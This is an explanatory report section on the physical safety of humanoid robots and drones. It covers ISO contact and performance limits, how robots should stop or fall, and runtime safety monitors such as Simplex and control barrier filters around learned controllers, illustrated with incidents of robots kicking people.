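On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot performing martial-arts moves at an amusement park in China's Xinjiang region kicked a boy in the abdomen. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* identifies the robot as probably a Unitree G1. Reportedly, no clear barriers separated the robot from the children. The boy's mother said he wasn't seriously hurt, and nobody has established why the kick hit him.

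ISO's contact limits didn't apply to this robot, but they can still be used for comparison. According to Hartmann and colleagues, ISO 10218-1:2025 excludes consumer products and service robots for the public. A G1 weighs around 35 kilograms, according to Asianet Newsable, so ISO's estimate gives an effective mass of 17.5 kilograms. For a brief blow to an adult's abdomen, the permitted speed would then be about 0.6 metres per second. A leg alone probably has a lower effective mass, but even 5 kilograms would allow only about 1 metre per second. No report gives the speed of the robot's foot, though a spinning kick is presumably faster than that. If so, the kick exceeded the limit for adults, and we can't learn from this case whether a robot that respected the adult limits would be safe around children.

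There are good reasons to doubt that these limits protect children. All the Mainz volunteers were adults, and it would be unethical to press on children until it hurts. Adjusting the formula only for a child's weight raises the permitted speed, because a lighter body recoils more easily. If the effective mass of the abdomen falls from 40 kilograms to 15, the limit for the 17.5-kilogram robot rises from 0.63 to 0.77 metres per second. The formula doesn't account for the child then hitting the ground.

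Children are also shorter, so a foot swinging at the height of an adult's thigh may be level with a small child's face, where ISO's sustained limit is 65 newtons, compared with 220 for the thigh. In November 2025, a robot at a science museum in Hubei province kicked a five-year-old girl in the face, and she lost four teeth. City News Service's *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her* reports that a staff member operating the robot by remote control misjudged the safe distance.

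One cautious rule for public places would apply the face limit to every contact at child height. The 10-kilogram arm from the earlier example could then move at only about 0.14 metres per second, even if the child were free to recoil. That might be fast enough for a robot that hands out leaflets, but not for one that dances. It would also be too slow for the legs of any self-balancing robot, which has to move its feet quickly to catch itself when it stumbles.

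For such machines, the designer has to move to ISO 12100's second step and keep people out of reach. The manager of one Chinese amusement park told 中国新闻周刊 that operators typically put the robot on a stage or behind a cordon and post a safety officer, but that the industry has no common standard and these measures are voluntary (*5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人*, 2026). A cordon also has to be wider than the robot's reach. Asianet Newsable describes a robot, believed to be a G1, whose arm hit a child during a routine inside a cordoned-off area.

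### When a weak arm holds a knife

A robot arm too weak to bruise anyone can still cut someone if it holds a blade. Injury depends on pressure, which is force divided by contact area, and a blade's edge has very little area. ISO/TS 15066 limits sustained pressure on the forearm to roughly 190 newtons per square centimetre. If a knife's edge touches one square millimetre of skin, a force of about 2 newtons, the weight of a large apple, reaches that limit. Even with the limit doubled for brief contact, the arm in the worked example could move at only about 1.5 centimetres per second.

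The result is only illustrative, because the test measured when pressure on skin becomes painful, not when skin is cut. Even so, the arm's weakness offers little protection once it holds a blade. Better data may come from work such as *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* (2026), which includes thresholds for shearing contact with the hand and fingers, based on pig tissue as a substitute for human tissue.

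Since its 2025 revision, ISO 10218-2 has let a firm validate only an application as collaborative, meaning the arm together with its tool and task, and not the robot alone. That works in a factory, where an engineer chooses and fits the tool. A generalist robot in a kitchen picks up its own tools, so its maker can't list them in advance. The maker could program it not to pick up knives, but safety would then depend on the robot recognising a knife among other cutlery. A gripper too wide to close on a narrow handle would remove the need for recognition, but it couldn't hold forks, pens or toothbrushes either.

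### Capability caution and the cost of weakness

Cawthorne and Devos, engineers at the University of Southern Denmark, turn this kind of restraint into a general method. They define capability caution as "setting well-reasoned limits to the technology's capabilities during the design phase". Engineers usually try to maximise performance. Under capability caution, they would decide how much performance the task needs and stop there. The method has five principles:

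1. Design the drone for a specific context of use instead of as a platform that can carry anything.
2. Protect privacy, for example by leaving out sensors that the task doesn't need.
3. Consider jobs and human skills when deciding what to automate.
4. Consider safety, security and misuse, and set upper limits on payload, range, weight and speed.
5. Consider the future, including whether an acceptable drone will lead to unacceptable ones.

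One example is a drone to carry urgent blood samples from the Danish island of Ærø to the city of Svendborg, 25 kilometres away and mostly over water. Its payload is fixed at 85 grams, enough for two 10-millilitre samples with packaging and a temperature logger. The motor starts only when a sample of the right shape is in the cargo bay, which has no room for anything else. The small payload keeps the aircraft cheap and light, so it could do less harm in a crash.

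Limiting a machine's strength makes it less useful. The Ærø drone can't carry a bag of blood, which weighs about a kilogram, even when a patient urgently needs one. Cawthorne and Devos accept that specialised drones may cost more, since mass production favours one standard model, and that customers used to flexible machines may not want them. They suggest a family of drones that share a basic shape, with a larger version for blood bags. They also argue that limits can inspire better products, and cite an airport body scanner that won a US government tender by showing a cartoon figure instead of the passenger's naked body. One successful scanner is weak evidence about the market for drones, and the Ærø drone was still a prototype under construction in 2020.

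Capping a robot's force, speed, mass and energy suits jobs whose requirements an engineer can write down, such as carrying two tubes of blood across a strait. It is much harder to do for humanoids, because companies develop them for many jobs, some of which need the same capability that makes the robot dangerous. Lifting a 20-kilogram suitcase takes about 200 newtons, more than the 140 that ISO allows a robot to press against a person's chest. A robot that could never exceed 140 newtons could lift about 14 kilograms, enough for groceries but not for helping someone up from the floor. Even at low speed, a stronger arm can crush a person against a wall, so the robot's maker has to add safeguards that detect the person and stop the arm in time.

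## Stopping safely when cutting the power is dangerous

A sensor that detects a hand in front of a robot arm can't stop the arm if the relay it triggers has jammed. To show that the whole chain from sensor to motor will work in a machine, engineers usually follow ISO 13849, the standard for the parts of a control system that carry out safety functions.

### What a performance level promises

The designer starts by deciding how reliable each safety function has to be. Under ISO 13849's usual method, this depends on how severe the injury would be without the function, how often people are exposed to the hazard, and whether they could get out of the way. For an arm that could crush the skull of someone who works beside it all day, the function needs performance level d if that person would normally have time to step back, and level e if not. The table gives the range of dangerous failure rates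 for each level, where a dangerous failure is one that leaves the function unable to act when needed.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average running time per failure |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

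*A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), the report of a study group at the engineering association IEEE, states that ISO 10218 requires level d for the typical high-risk safety functions of industrial robots. Level d means a chance of failure between one in ten million and one in a million per hour. Such a failure is unlikely in any one robot, but 10,000 robots running 2,000 hours a year each would have between 2 and 20 of them annually. Most would hurt nobody, because a broken stop matters only if someone needs it before the fault is found.

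A simplified calculation shows how a design reaches its level. Suppose the switch and relay that stop an arm fail dangerously once in 50 years of continuous running, on average. That is 2.3 failures per million hours, or level c, and gives a 33% chance of a failure within 20 years. With a second switch and relay that can stop the arm on their own, the chance that both pairs fail within 20 years is 11%. This is still high because the first fault can go unnoticed for years until the second one occurs.

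Self-tests shorten that wait. If the controller regularly checks both channels, catches 90% of faults and keeps the arm off until a technician has repaired them, the chance of losing the stop within 20 years falls to about 1.6%, or 0.09 failures per million hours, which is just inside level e. But a voltage surge or a flooded cabinet can disable both channels at once. If such events cause 2% of each channel's failures, they add about 0.05 failures per million hours and the design drops back to level d.

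ISO 13849 uses a more detailed model based on the same factors. It limits a single channel without self-tests to level c, however good its parts are. A single channel with test equipment can reach level d, and level e requires duplicated channels.

### Why a humanoid can't simply switch off

A performance level grades how reliably a function acts, and for an arm bolted to the floor the right action is easy to specify. The control system removes power, spring-loaded brakes close, and the arm stops. Machinery standards define three kinds of stop. A category 0 stop removes power at once, a category 1 stop brings the machine to rest and then removes power, and a category 2 stop holds it still with the power on. An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, so it always ends with the power off and leaves the arm in the same safe state as a power cut would.

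Cutting power to a self-balancing robot creates a hazard. Prather and Keller point out that a humanoid may be unsafe even with every joint braked and powered off, since designers have to assume that a locked pose is unstable. Suppose a 90-kilogram humanoid freezes in mid-step, leaning at 5 degrees, with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor. It hits the ground about 1.1 seconds later, and the fall releases the 800 joules calculated earlier. A drone whose motors stop at 50 metres would reach the ground in 3.2 seconds at about 110 kilometres per hour, ignoring air resistance.

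Staying upright therefore becomes a safety function, but performance levels are a poor measure of it because they are based on how often components fail over time, and a humanoid with nothing broken can still fall on a wet floor. Prather and Keller argue that success rates in realistic conditions are a better measure of balance. They compare the problem to autonomous vehicles, for which ISO 21448 addresses hazards that arise when a system works as designed but isn't capable enough. When they wrote, no standard test existed for balance as a safety function. A robot could thus have a stop button rated at performance level d that very reliably triggers a crouch, even if the crouch itself works only nine times in ten.

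### Crouching, falling and wheels

Prather and Keller offer an example scale for how a robot behaves after an emergency stop, a fault or a power loss. The last column of the table adds what each behaviour depends on.

| Level | Behaviour | What has to work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to all components immediately | The power switch |
| 1 | Applies brakes to absorb the robot's energy | Brakes |
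| 2 | Curls up to cover pinch points and shrink the area it endangers, whatever is around it | Power, motors and joint control |
| 3 | Views its surroundings, then plans and makes the safest available move to a safe state | The same, plus sensors and planning |
| 3-1 | Does the same even after losing its main power source | The same, plus reserve power |
| 4 | Always operates so that a failure or power loss won't endanger people nearby | Correct behaviour before the fault |

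A higher level isn't safer after every fault. Level 3 relies on cameras and planning software, which may be the parts that have failed. At Level 4, the robot doesn't need either after the fault. For example, it could always hold a pose from which it would collapse away from a person, though this is hard with people on both sides.

A controlled crouch works like a category 1 stop. The robot finishes its step so that both feet are on the floor, bends its hips and knees while keeping its weight over its feet, and settles into a kneel or squat that it can hold without power. The brakes lock and the motors switch off only after it has settled. If this takes three seconds at 500 watts, it uses 0.4 watt-hours, a few per cent of the energy in a phone battery. Losing the main battery is therefore fairly easy to design for. A broken knee or a fault in the balance software is much harder, because the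 robot needs working knees and balance software to crouch.

If the robot can't recover its balance, it can make the fall less harmful. It might turn towards empty floor, bend its legs to lose height, tuck in its arms and land on padding. Lowering the centre of mass from 0.9 to 0.45 metres before toppling would halve the energy left for the impact. Prather and Keller suggest testing this by disturbing a robot and checking that it falls in the predetermined direction. They also mention airbags, and overhead gantries in hazardous areas. In a braced fall, the robot has about a second to find empty floor, and there may be none in a crowd.

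A wide wheeled base removes most of the problem by design, which is the first step in ISO 12100. A robot with three or more wheels and a low centre of mass stays upright without power, unlike one that balances on two wheels, so an ordinary emergency stop works. It can still tip over if it reaches too far. A 40-kilogram robot whose base extends 25 centimetres from its centre will tip if it holds more than about 18 kilograms at 80 centimetres from its centre, and a lighter load can tip it if it brakes hard. Wheels can't climb stairs, but on a flat warehouse floor a maker ought to have a good reason for choosing legs.

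### When a drone loses its link or a motor

A drone that loses its radio link still has working motors, so it has time to reach a safe state. A common first response is to hover and wait for the link to recover. Hovering drains the battery, so the software needs a time limit and an action to take when it expires.

The next step is often to return, which means climbing above known obstacles, flying to the takeoff point and landing there. Suppose a drone with an airspeed of 10 metres per second loses its link 3 kilometres away. The flight home takes five minutes in still air but ten against a wind of 5 metres per second. With eight minutes of battery left, the drone would come down 600 metres short. Its software therefore has to keep checking whether home is within range and, if it isn't, divert to a closer site while the drone can still reach one. Returning is also a poor choice if the takeoff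 point was a boat that has since moved.

In a forced landing, the drone descends under power before the battery runs out. Landing straight down may be safe over a field but dangerous over a motorway. On flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), the pilot can't look for a clear spot, so the operator can load a list of suitable sites before takeoff. Fixing the whole sequence in advance also lets air traffic controllers know where the drone will go if it stops communicating.

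Losing a motor leaves less time. If one propeller fails on a four-propeller drone that can lift twice its weight, the drone can stay level only by spinning. Roughly two propellers then carry its whole weight, with no thrust to spare. A six-propeller drone with the same total lift can switch off the propeller opposite the failed one and still lift about 1.3 times its weight. That is enough for a controlled landing, but the extra parts add mass and cost.

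A parachute is the last resort when the remaining motors can't keep the drone under control. Cutting motor power is right in this case, because the propellers should stop before the parachute opens so that they don't catch its lines. The parachute also needs its own trigger and battery, because the flight computer may have caused the emergency. If the parachute takes 1.5 seconds to open, the drone falls about 11 metres first, so it offers no protection close to the ground. A 4-kilogram drone descending under its parachute at 5 metres per second hits the ground with 50 joules of kinetic energy. At that speed, if the parachute opens at 100 metres in a wind of 8 metres per second, the drone drifts about 160 metres and may land somewhere more dangerous.

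### What the new standard and the IEEE group would add

ISO 25785-1, the planned standard for self-balancing robots in workplaces, covers significant hazards in intended use and misuse that the maker can reasonably foresee, which should include pushing the robot. It excludes airborne robots, robots that people ride or wear, and dangerous loads such as molten metal or acid.

Carole Franklin of A3 named falls after a power loss as one of the new hazards the draft standard has to address, ZDNet Korea reports. The standard was still a committee draft in June 2026, is due around May 2028, and won't apply to a humanoid in a shop. Under the 2014 edition of ISO 13482, designers of that robot should minimise instability due to failure or foreseeable misuse, but Prather and Keller note that this edition doesn't address robots that balance actively.

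The IEEE group recommends classifying all robots by their physical capabilities, their behaviour and where people use them, without first defining a humanoid. Its example scale for mobility runs from fixed robots through statically stable, balancing and stepping robots to climbing ones. Another scale covers the people nearby, from nobody to children and patients. Regulators could combine the scales and require better fall behaviour from a stepping robot among untrained people than from one in a closed factory.

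The group wants common stability tests and measurements first, then safety thresholds based on them. Its example tests include pushing a standing robot, having it walk on uneven ground with a load, and knocking it over to measure the impact and its final pose. It suggests that IEEE and the standards body ASTM develop the tests, while ISO and its electrical counterpart IEC set the thresholds. The group accepts that nobody can test every combination of task, floor and disturbance, so it also wants limits inside the controller, such as a rule that the robot may take a step only if it can still recover its balance afterwards.

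The recommendations on interaction draw on 50 survey responses from experts and laypeople and 12 interviews, so they reflect informed opinion more than experiments. The group advises makers to match a robot's appearance to its abilities, because people who overestimate a robot may not be careful enough around it. It also wants robots to signal their intentions in several ways at once, such as speech, lights and predictable movement.

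The group's most concrete idea is a zone around the robot with a radius equal to the robot's height, adjusted for the direction it's moving. When someone enters the zone, the robot would keep both feet on the ground and almost stop moving. Prather and Keller present this only as an illustration. For a humanoid 163 centimetres tall, the average in their survey of models, the zone would cover about 8 square metres and block most corridors.

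### Should contact trigger a stop?

At the end of August 2026, a customer in an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia, offered his hand to a humanoid robot the shop presented as a consultant. When it didn't respond, he pushed it lightly. Mint's *Russian store robot video viral* reports that the robot then moved towards him, swinging its arms and kicking, until an employee grabbed it from behind. Mint reports no injuries. The shop posted the footage on 31 August, and it spread in September. Novinky's *Zákazník v ruském obchodě strčil do humanoida, ten zaútočil* (2026) also dates the incident to the end of August.

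Nobody has published a technical explanation of why the robot appeared to kick a customer. ENTER.CO's *Robot humanoide es empujado por un cliente y parece responder con patadas* lists a fault, a programmed routine, balance recovery and human control as possibilities, and adds that nobody has confirmed the robot's model. The video may also be an advertisement. Monitor's *Robot v ruski trgovini napadel stranko* (2026) reports suspicions that the shop staged it, partly because the shop released the footage.

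Balance recovery can produce sudden leg movements. The IEEE group mentions the capture point as one measure of stability. This is the place where a robot has to put its foot to come to rest. In the simplest model, its distance from the centre of mass is v√(h/g), where v is the robot's speed, h is the height of its centre of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If a push sends a robot backwards at 0.5 metres per second and its centre of mass is 0.6 metres high, the capture point is 12 centimetres behind the centre of mass. A robot whose heels extend only 8 centimetres behind it has to step quickly or fall.

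However, a robot pushed from the front needs to step backwards to keep its balance, and this one advanced on the customer. The Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức describes it swaying and pausing briefly before it moved towards him. A sensor error or an overcorrection could explain the advance, but a programmed routine or a person with a remote control seems at least as plausible.

Whatever happened in Saratov, designers have to decide what a robot should do when somebody pushes it. According to Kiến Thức, the robot may fall on someone if contact cuts the motors, but if the motors stay on, a faulty controller can keep moving it with considerable energy. It is probably best if unexpected contact immediately cancels the task and any gesture but leaves the balance system on. The robot would take only the steps it needs to keep its balance, preferably away from the person, and then crouch and switch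 off.

This works only if the maker separates balance from the rest of the robot's behaviour. If a single learned controller produces both, there may be no reliable way to cancel a kick while keeping the recovery step. A separate limit on foot height could help, since recovering on a flat floor rarely requires lifting a foot to waist height. The limit would have to be looser on stairs, and it wouldn't protect toddlers or anyone's shins. The robot also has to distinguish a push from contact that is part of its job, or it will crouch when someone shakes its hand.

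### Who may press the stop, and from where

The emergency stop for a fixed robot arm in a workshop can be placed outside the arm's reach, but a humanoid walks around, so a fixed button may be far away when somebody needs it. A button on the robot's body moves with it, but Prather and Keller note that pressing it means approaching the robot just when that may be dangerous, and that some people with disabilities may be unable to reach it. They want stops accessible to the people interacting with the robot, and suggest that this may require new kinds of remote control.

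An operator holding a remote may still be within the robot's reach. Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (2026), citing Reuters, describes a demonstration in China, reported on 17 September, in which a humanoid kicked its developer and knocked the remote control out of his hand. He avoided a second kick and was not injured. If the remote was the only way to stop the robot, the first kick left him unable to stop it. A rule could require the operator to stand beyond the reach of the robot's limbs and a second person to hold another stop control.

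A wireless stop also has to work when its signal fails. In one common design, the remote transmits continuously and the robot stops when it loses the signal, so a flat battery in the remote also stops the robot. In a building with patchy reception, a humanoid might then stop and crouch several times a day, and staff would be tempted to disable the function. A wireless stop also needs protection against strangers triggering or blocking it.

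Who should be allowed to press a stop button depends on what it does. A false alarm that makes a humanoid crouch loses a minute of work, so anyone nearby should be able to trigger it, including an untrained customer. Cutting all power could drop the robot on someone, which is a reason to reserve that control for trained staff and guard it against accidental use. Restarting should also require a trained person who has checked the area. A drone pilot similarly needs separate controls for "land now" and "motors off", and bystanders shouldn't have either, because they can't judge what lies below the aircraft.

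Even a well-placed stop button is too slow for some accidents. A person needs a fraction of a second to notice a robot's kick and longer to find the button, and by then the foot may already have landed. Only an automatic stop could prevent the first blow, and it would have to detect the dangerous command before the leg moved.

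## Independent safety monitors around learned controllers

A safety monitor checks each command on its way to a robot's motors and replaces any that fails the check, so it can stop a dangerous movement, such as a kick, before it starts. The monitor is separate from the controller and simpler. Some military aircraft already carry one. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a tight turn over Arizona, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicted the crash, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up. In principle, the same arrangement works with a neural network at the controls, because the monitor's check doesn't depend on how the controller chooses a command.

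### Why nobody can check a learned controller line by line

In hand-written drone software, the rule "return home when the battery falls below 20%" takes a few lines of code. A reviewer can read the code and test it at 19%, 20% and 21%. Engineers call this kind of evidence design-time assurance, and aviation authorities traditionally expect it for every component on an aircraft.

A learned controller has no such lines to read. Its code mostly multiplies and adds, while its behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training. No reviewer can identify which of these numbers keep a robot arm still when a child is near. Nobody can test every input either. The number of possible colour images of only 100 by 100 pixels has more than 72,000 digits, and a controller that handles one image well may fail on another that looks the same to a person. Researchers have proved some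 properties of neural networks, but *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still describes complete verification of realistic learned systems as out of reach.

Running two copies of a neural network improves reliability much less than duplicating a stop circuit does, because both copies misread the same image at the same moment. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) gives such correlated faults as a reason to combine different algorithms or kinds of sensor instead of copies.

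The proposed answer is to leave the learned controller unverified and put a small, verified monitor between it and the motors. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021), a white paper on robots for hazardous sites, recommends that a machine-learning classifier never drive motors directly without a "more analysable 'governor'" to check its output. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verifying the monitor doesn't get harder as the controller grows more complex, and that engineers needn't repeat the work whenever the controller changes. Repeating it would hardly be practical for a company that retrains its humanoid robot's software every month.

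### The Simplex architecture

The usual design for such a monitor is the Simplex architecture, in which the monitor switches between a high-performance controller and a simple backup. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the name to a 1998 paper by Seto and others, and the principle to Lui Sha's 2001 article "Using simplicity to control complexity". The Boeing 777 is an example from before the deep-learning era. According to *Certified Control* (2021), it has a complex main controller and a simpler secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747, and the aircraft is kept within limits that the simpler controller can handle.

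The difficult part is deciding when to switch to the backup controller. Switching only after the robot breaks a limit is too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but certainly will. They therefore define a safe set that is smaller than the set of states that currently satisfy the limits. It contains only the states from which the backup controller can keep the robot within the limits from then on.

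Many times a second, the monitor predicts where the next command would take the machine. If that state is in the safe set, the command goes through; otherwise, the backup controller takes over. The machine never leaves the safe set because it starts there, and both the approved commands and the backup controller keep it there. This holds even if the learned controller is badly trained or hostile.

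Engineers can calculate the safe set in advance for a simple machine, but for a complicated one the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre during operation, as Auto GCAS does when it compares the path of a pull-up with a map of the terrain. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) check each manoeuvre at run time, so they don't need to prove in advance that the backup controller works. If the backup fails to find a new safe manoeuvre, the machine can follow the last one that passed the check. In one of their case studies, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding, although the networks sometimes produced unsafe commands.

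The monitor also needs a rule for handing control back. If it returns control the instant the danger has passed, the machine may alternate between the two controllers many times a second, which wears out motors and could topple a walking robot. Auto GCAS, for example, holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a clear course.

False alarms may be an even bigger problem in practice. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn Auto GCAS off. People could also turn off a monitor that keeps stopping a robot for no reason. Auto GCAS's developers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions", and designed it to act only after an alert pilot would have done so. To find that point, they had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. The study led to a 1.5-second limit, so a recovery that starts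 with less time than that to spare doesn't count as a nuisance.

### What ASTM F3269 asks for

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), or F3269-21, applies this design to drones. It calls the unverified part the complex function, and surrounds it with four components that the designer has to verify:

- The input manager checks incoming data for consistency, for example by comparing independent measurements with a model of how the aircraft moves.
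- The safety monitor watches the aircraft, the complex function or both, and decides which source of commands to use.
- The switch passes on commands from that source only.
- One or more recovery functions keep the aircraft in a safe state.

The monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches a limit, so the designer sets the trigger threshold far enough inside the limit for the recovery to work. Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped revise the practice, explain that the four components need the level of assurance that the complex function would have needed on its own. The engineering effort therefore moves to simpler parts.

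They also describe a coverage rule, which says that wherever the complex function operates, there must be a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can deal with it. Suppose a delivery drone's learned controller can fly in winds of up to 14 metres per second, but its emergency landing works only up to 10. The designer then has to improve the landing or keep the drone on the ground in winds above 10.

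According to ASTM, one benefit is that the maker could upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. That seems right as long as the new version stays within the covered conditions. ASTM also allows a human to serve as the recovery function, which suits an aircraft with a safety pilot but not a household robot whose owner is asleep. When ASTM wrote the practice, no authority had accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial drones with such functions, so a maker that followed F3269 could still have to persuade the regulator.

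### Speed-and-separation monitoring near people

On the factory floor, the most familiar monitor of this kind is speed-and-separation monitoring, one of the four ways of sharing a space in ISO/TS 15066. A laser scanner or similar sensor measures the distance to the nearest person, and the robot slows or stops if that distance falls below a minimum. The minimum ensures that the robot has stopped before the person can reach it:

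S = v_H(T_R + T_S) + v_R T_R + B + C

Here v_H is the person's speed towards the robot and v_R is the robot's speed towards the person. T_R is the time the system takes to react, T_S the time the robot takes to stop, and B the distance it covers while braking. The margin C, which combines several terms of ISO's formula, allows for measurement errors and for how far someone can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects them.

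When a person's speed isn't measured, designers usually assume 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk. Suppose the robot moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds, then takes another 0.3 seconds and 15 centimetres to stop, and the safety margin is 20 centimetres. The minimum distance between robot and person is 1.6 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 1.09 metres. At 0.25 metres per second, with the same brakes, it falls to about half a metre. A robot can therefore keep working near people by slowing down as they approach.

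The method works poorly for self-balancing robots. If stopping means the three-second crouch described earlier, a person walks 4.8 metres while the robot settles, and the minimum distance exceeds 5 metres. A humanoid could hardly work in an ordinary room under that rule, unless the standard counts it as stopped once its arms are still and both feet are on the floor.

### Control barrier functions

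Speed-and-separation monitoring usually works in steps, such as full speed, reduced speed and stop. A control barrier function works similarly but continuously, and it corrects a command instead of discarding it.

The designer first chooses a function h(x) of the robot's state x that measures how much safety margin is left. The safe set consists of all states with h(x) ≥ 0. The robot then has to satisfy one condition at every moment:

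dh/dt ≥ −γh

Here γ is a positive constant and dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes. The condition lets the margin shrink at a rate of at most γ times its current size. At that maximum rate, h(t) = h(0)e^(−γt), which approaches zero but never reaches it, so a robot that starts in the safe set stays there. With γ = 1 per second, a 1-metre margin takes at least one second to shrink to 37 centimetres and at least three seconds to shrink to 5 centimetres.

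Suppose a robot must stay at least half a metre from a person who is standing still. If d is the distance between them, then h = d − 0.5 metres. When the robot approaches at speed v, dh/dt = −v and the condition becomes v ≤ γ(d − 0.5). With γ = 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 1.0 metre per second from 1.5 metres away, at up to 0.2 metres per second from 0.7 metres, and not at all from half a metre.

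The monitor, which researchers call a safety filter in this case, then looks for the permitted command closest to the one the learned controller wanted:

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh

Here u_des is the velocity that the controller asks for and u is the velocity the motors receive. With one person standing still, the solution is short enough to write out. Let n be the direction from the robot to the person, so that n·u_des is the speed of approach. If n·u_des ≤ γh, the command passes unchanged. Otherwise the filter removes only the excess:

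u = u_des − (n·u_des − γh)n

If the robot is 0.7 metres from the person and its controller commands 0.8 metres per second towards them and 0.3 sideways, the filter cuts the speed towards the person to 0.2 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. The robot edges past the person, whereas a Simplex monitor would have switched to its backup and perhaps stopped. With many obstacles, each adds its own condition, and a computer solves the problem numerically.

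### How delay and weak brakes weaken the guarantee

The calculation assumes that the robot has an exact distance reading at every instant and can change speed immediately. Suppose its distance readings are 0.2 seconds old and it can brake at only 0.4 metres per second squared because it is carrying a tall load. It approaches at 1.0 metre per second, the speed the rule permits at 1.5 metres. By the time the filter receives the 1.5-metre reading, the person is 1.3 metres away. The robot needs another 1.25 metres to stop (1²/(2 × 0.4)), so it comes to rest 5 centimetres from the person instead of 50 centimetres.

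The remedy is to include the stopping distance in the safe set, as Hobbs and colleagues do for a car approaching a wall. With a delay τ and a maximum deceleration a, the new margin is h = d − 0.5 − vτ − v²/(2a). The table compares the original speed limit with the highest speed that keeps this margin at or above zero. The robot must obey the lower limit.

| Distance to the person (m) | Limit from v ≤ γ(d − 0.5) (m/s) | Limit with delay and weak brakes (m/s) |
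|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.19 |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.82 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.33 |

The correction works only if the designer knows the delay and how hard the robot can brake. If a wet floor halves the braking force, the limits in the last column are too high again.

The original condition is harder to meet when the person is moving. If she walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, it becomes v ≤ γ(d − 0.5) − 1.6. The robot would have to back away at 0.6 metres per second when she is 1.5 metres away, and at 1.4 metres per second when she is 0.7 metres away. If a wall blocks its retreat, no command satisfies the condition. The robot therefore can't guarantee its distance from someone who keeps walking towards it, only that it will have stopped by the time she arrives. Speed-and-separation monitoring requires no more than that.

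### A test on a learned robot arm

Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, put a control barrier function filter around π0.5, a vision-language-action model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The model doesn't need to be retrained. The filter represents the robot as a cloud of points on its surface and applies the barrier condition at every point. When the gripper picks something up, the filter adds points for the object.

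The team tested the filter in simulation on SafeLIBERO, a benchmark of 16 tabletop tasks with obstacles near the target or in the arm's path. Each method ran 1,600 episodes. For comparison, the team used its own protocol to rerun VLSA, an earlier filter that protects only the gripper.

| Method | No collision (%) | Task completed (%) | Completed without collision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 with no filter | 23.1 | 49.1 | 18.3 |
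| VLSA | 73.0 | 68.1 | 54.4 |
| VLPSA | 91.2 | 55.5 | 52.1 |

The filter raised task success overall, because a robot that knocks over an obstacle often spoils its own task. Success rose from 39.5% to 53.0% in long tasks with several steps, but fell from 49.5% to 39.0% in tasks that varied the target object, often because the learned model kept steering the robot toward something the filter blocked it from touching. The more cautious VLPSA had about a third as many collisions as VLSA, but its success rate was 12.6 percentage points lower. When the team left out the points for held objects, collision avoidance dropped to 76.7%, so a filter that guards only the robot's own body fails to prevent many collisions.

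The filter has a mathematical guarantee, yet almost 9% of episodes still included a collision. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute these collisions to obstacles that the sensors never observed, objects that slipped in the gripper, and quirks of the simulator's contact model that broke the assumption that the arm follows its velocity commands. The scenes were deliberately crowded, so the figure doesn't predict how often a robot would hit something in a tidy kitchen. But the simulation also had noiseless sensing, whereas a real robot has to cope with glare, dirt and people standing behind doors.

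Other tests also make sensing or timing easier. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) tests a camera-only filter for mobile robots near a moving person, but gives the older filters in its comparison the person's true position. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) uses obstacles on SafeLIBERO that move at a speed chosen so that a competent filter should succeed.

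Wilkinson and colleagues also ran their filter on a real robot arm with two laser scanners and two stereo cameras. Each second, the learned model planned movements 10 times, the obstacle map updated 40 times and the filter ran 150 times. In one continuous trial, the arm put a banana in a bowl twice while a person and a ball repeatedly entered its workspace, and the safety margin stayed positive throughout. This shows that the method can run fast enough on real hardware, but a handful of trials is too few to establish a failure rate.

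In the hardware set-up, the arm has to touch the banana, so the system uses a learned object detector to find the banana and delete it from the map of obstacles. If the detector mistook a hand for the banana, the filter would presumably let the arm close on the hand. A monitor that relies on a learned model can fail when that model is wrong, however carefully engineers have verified the rest.

### Safe-ROS

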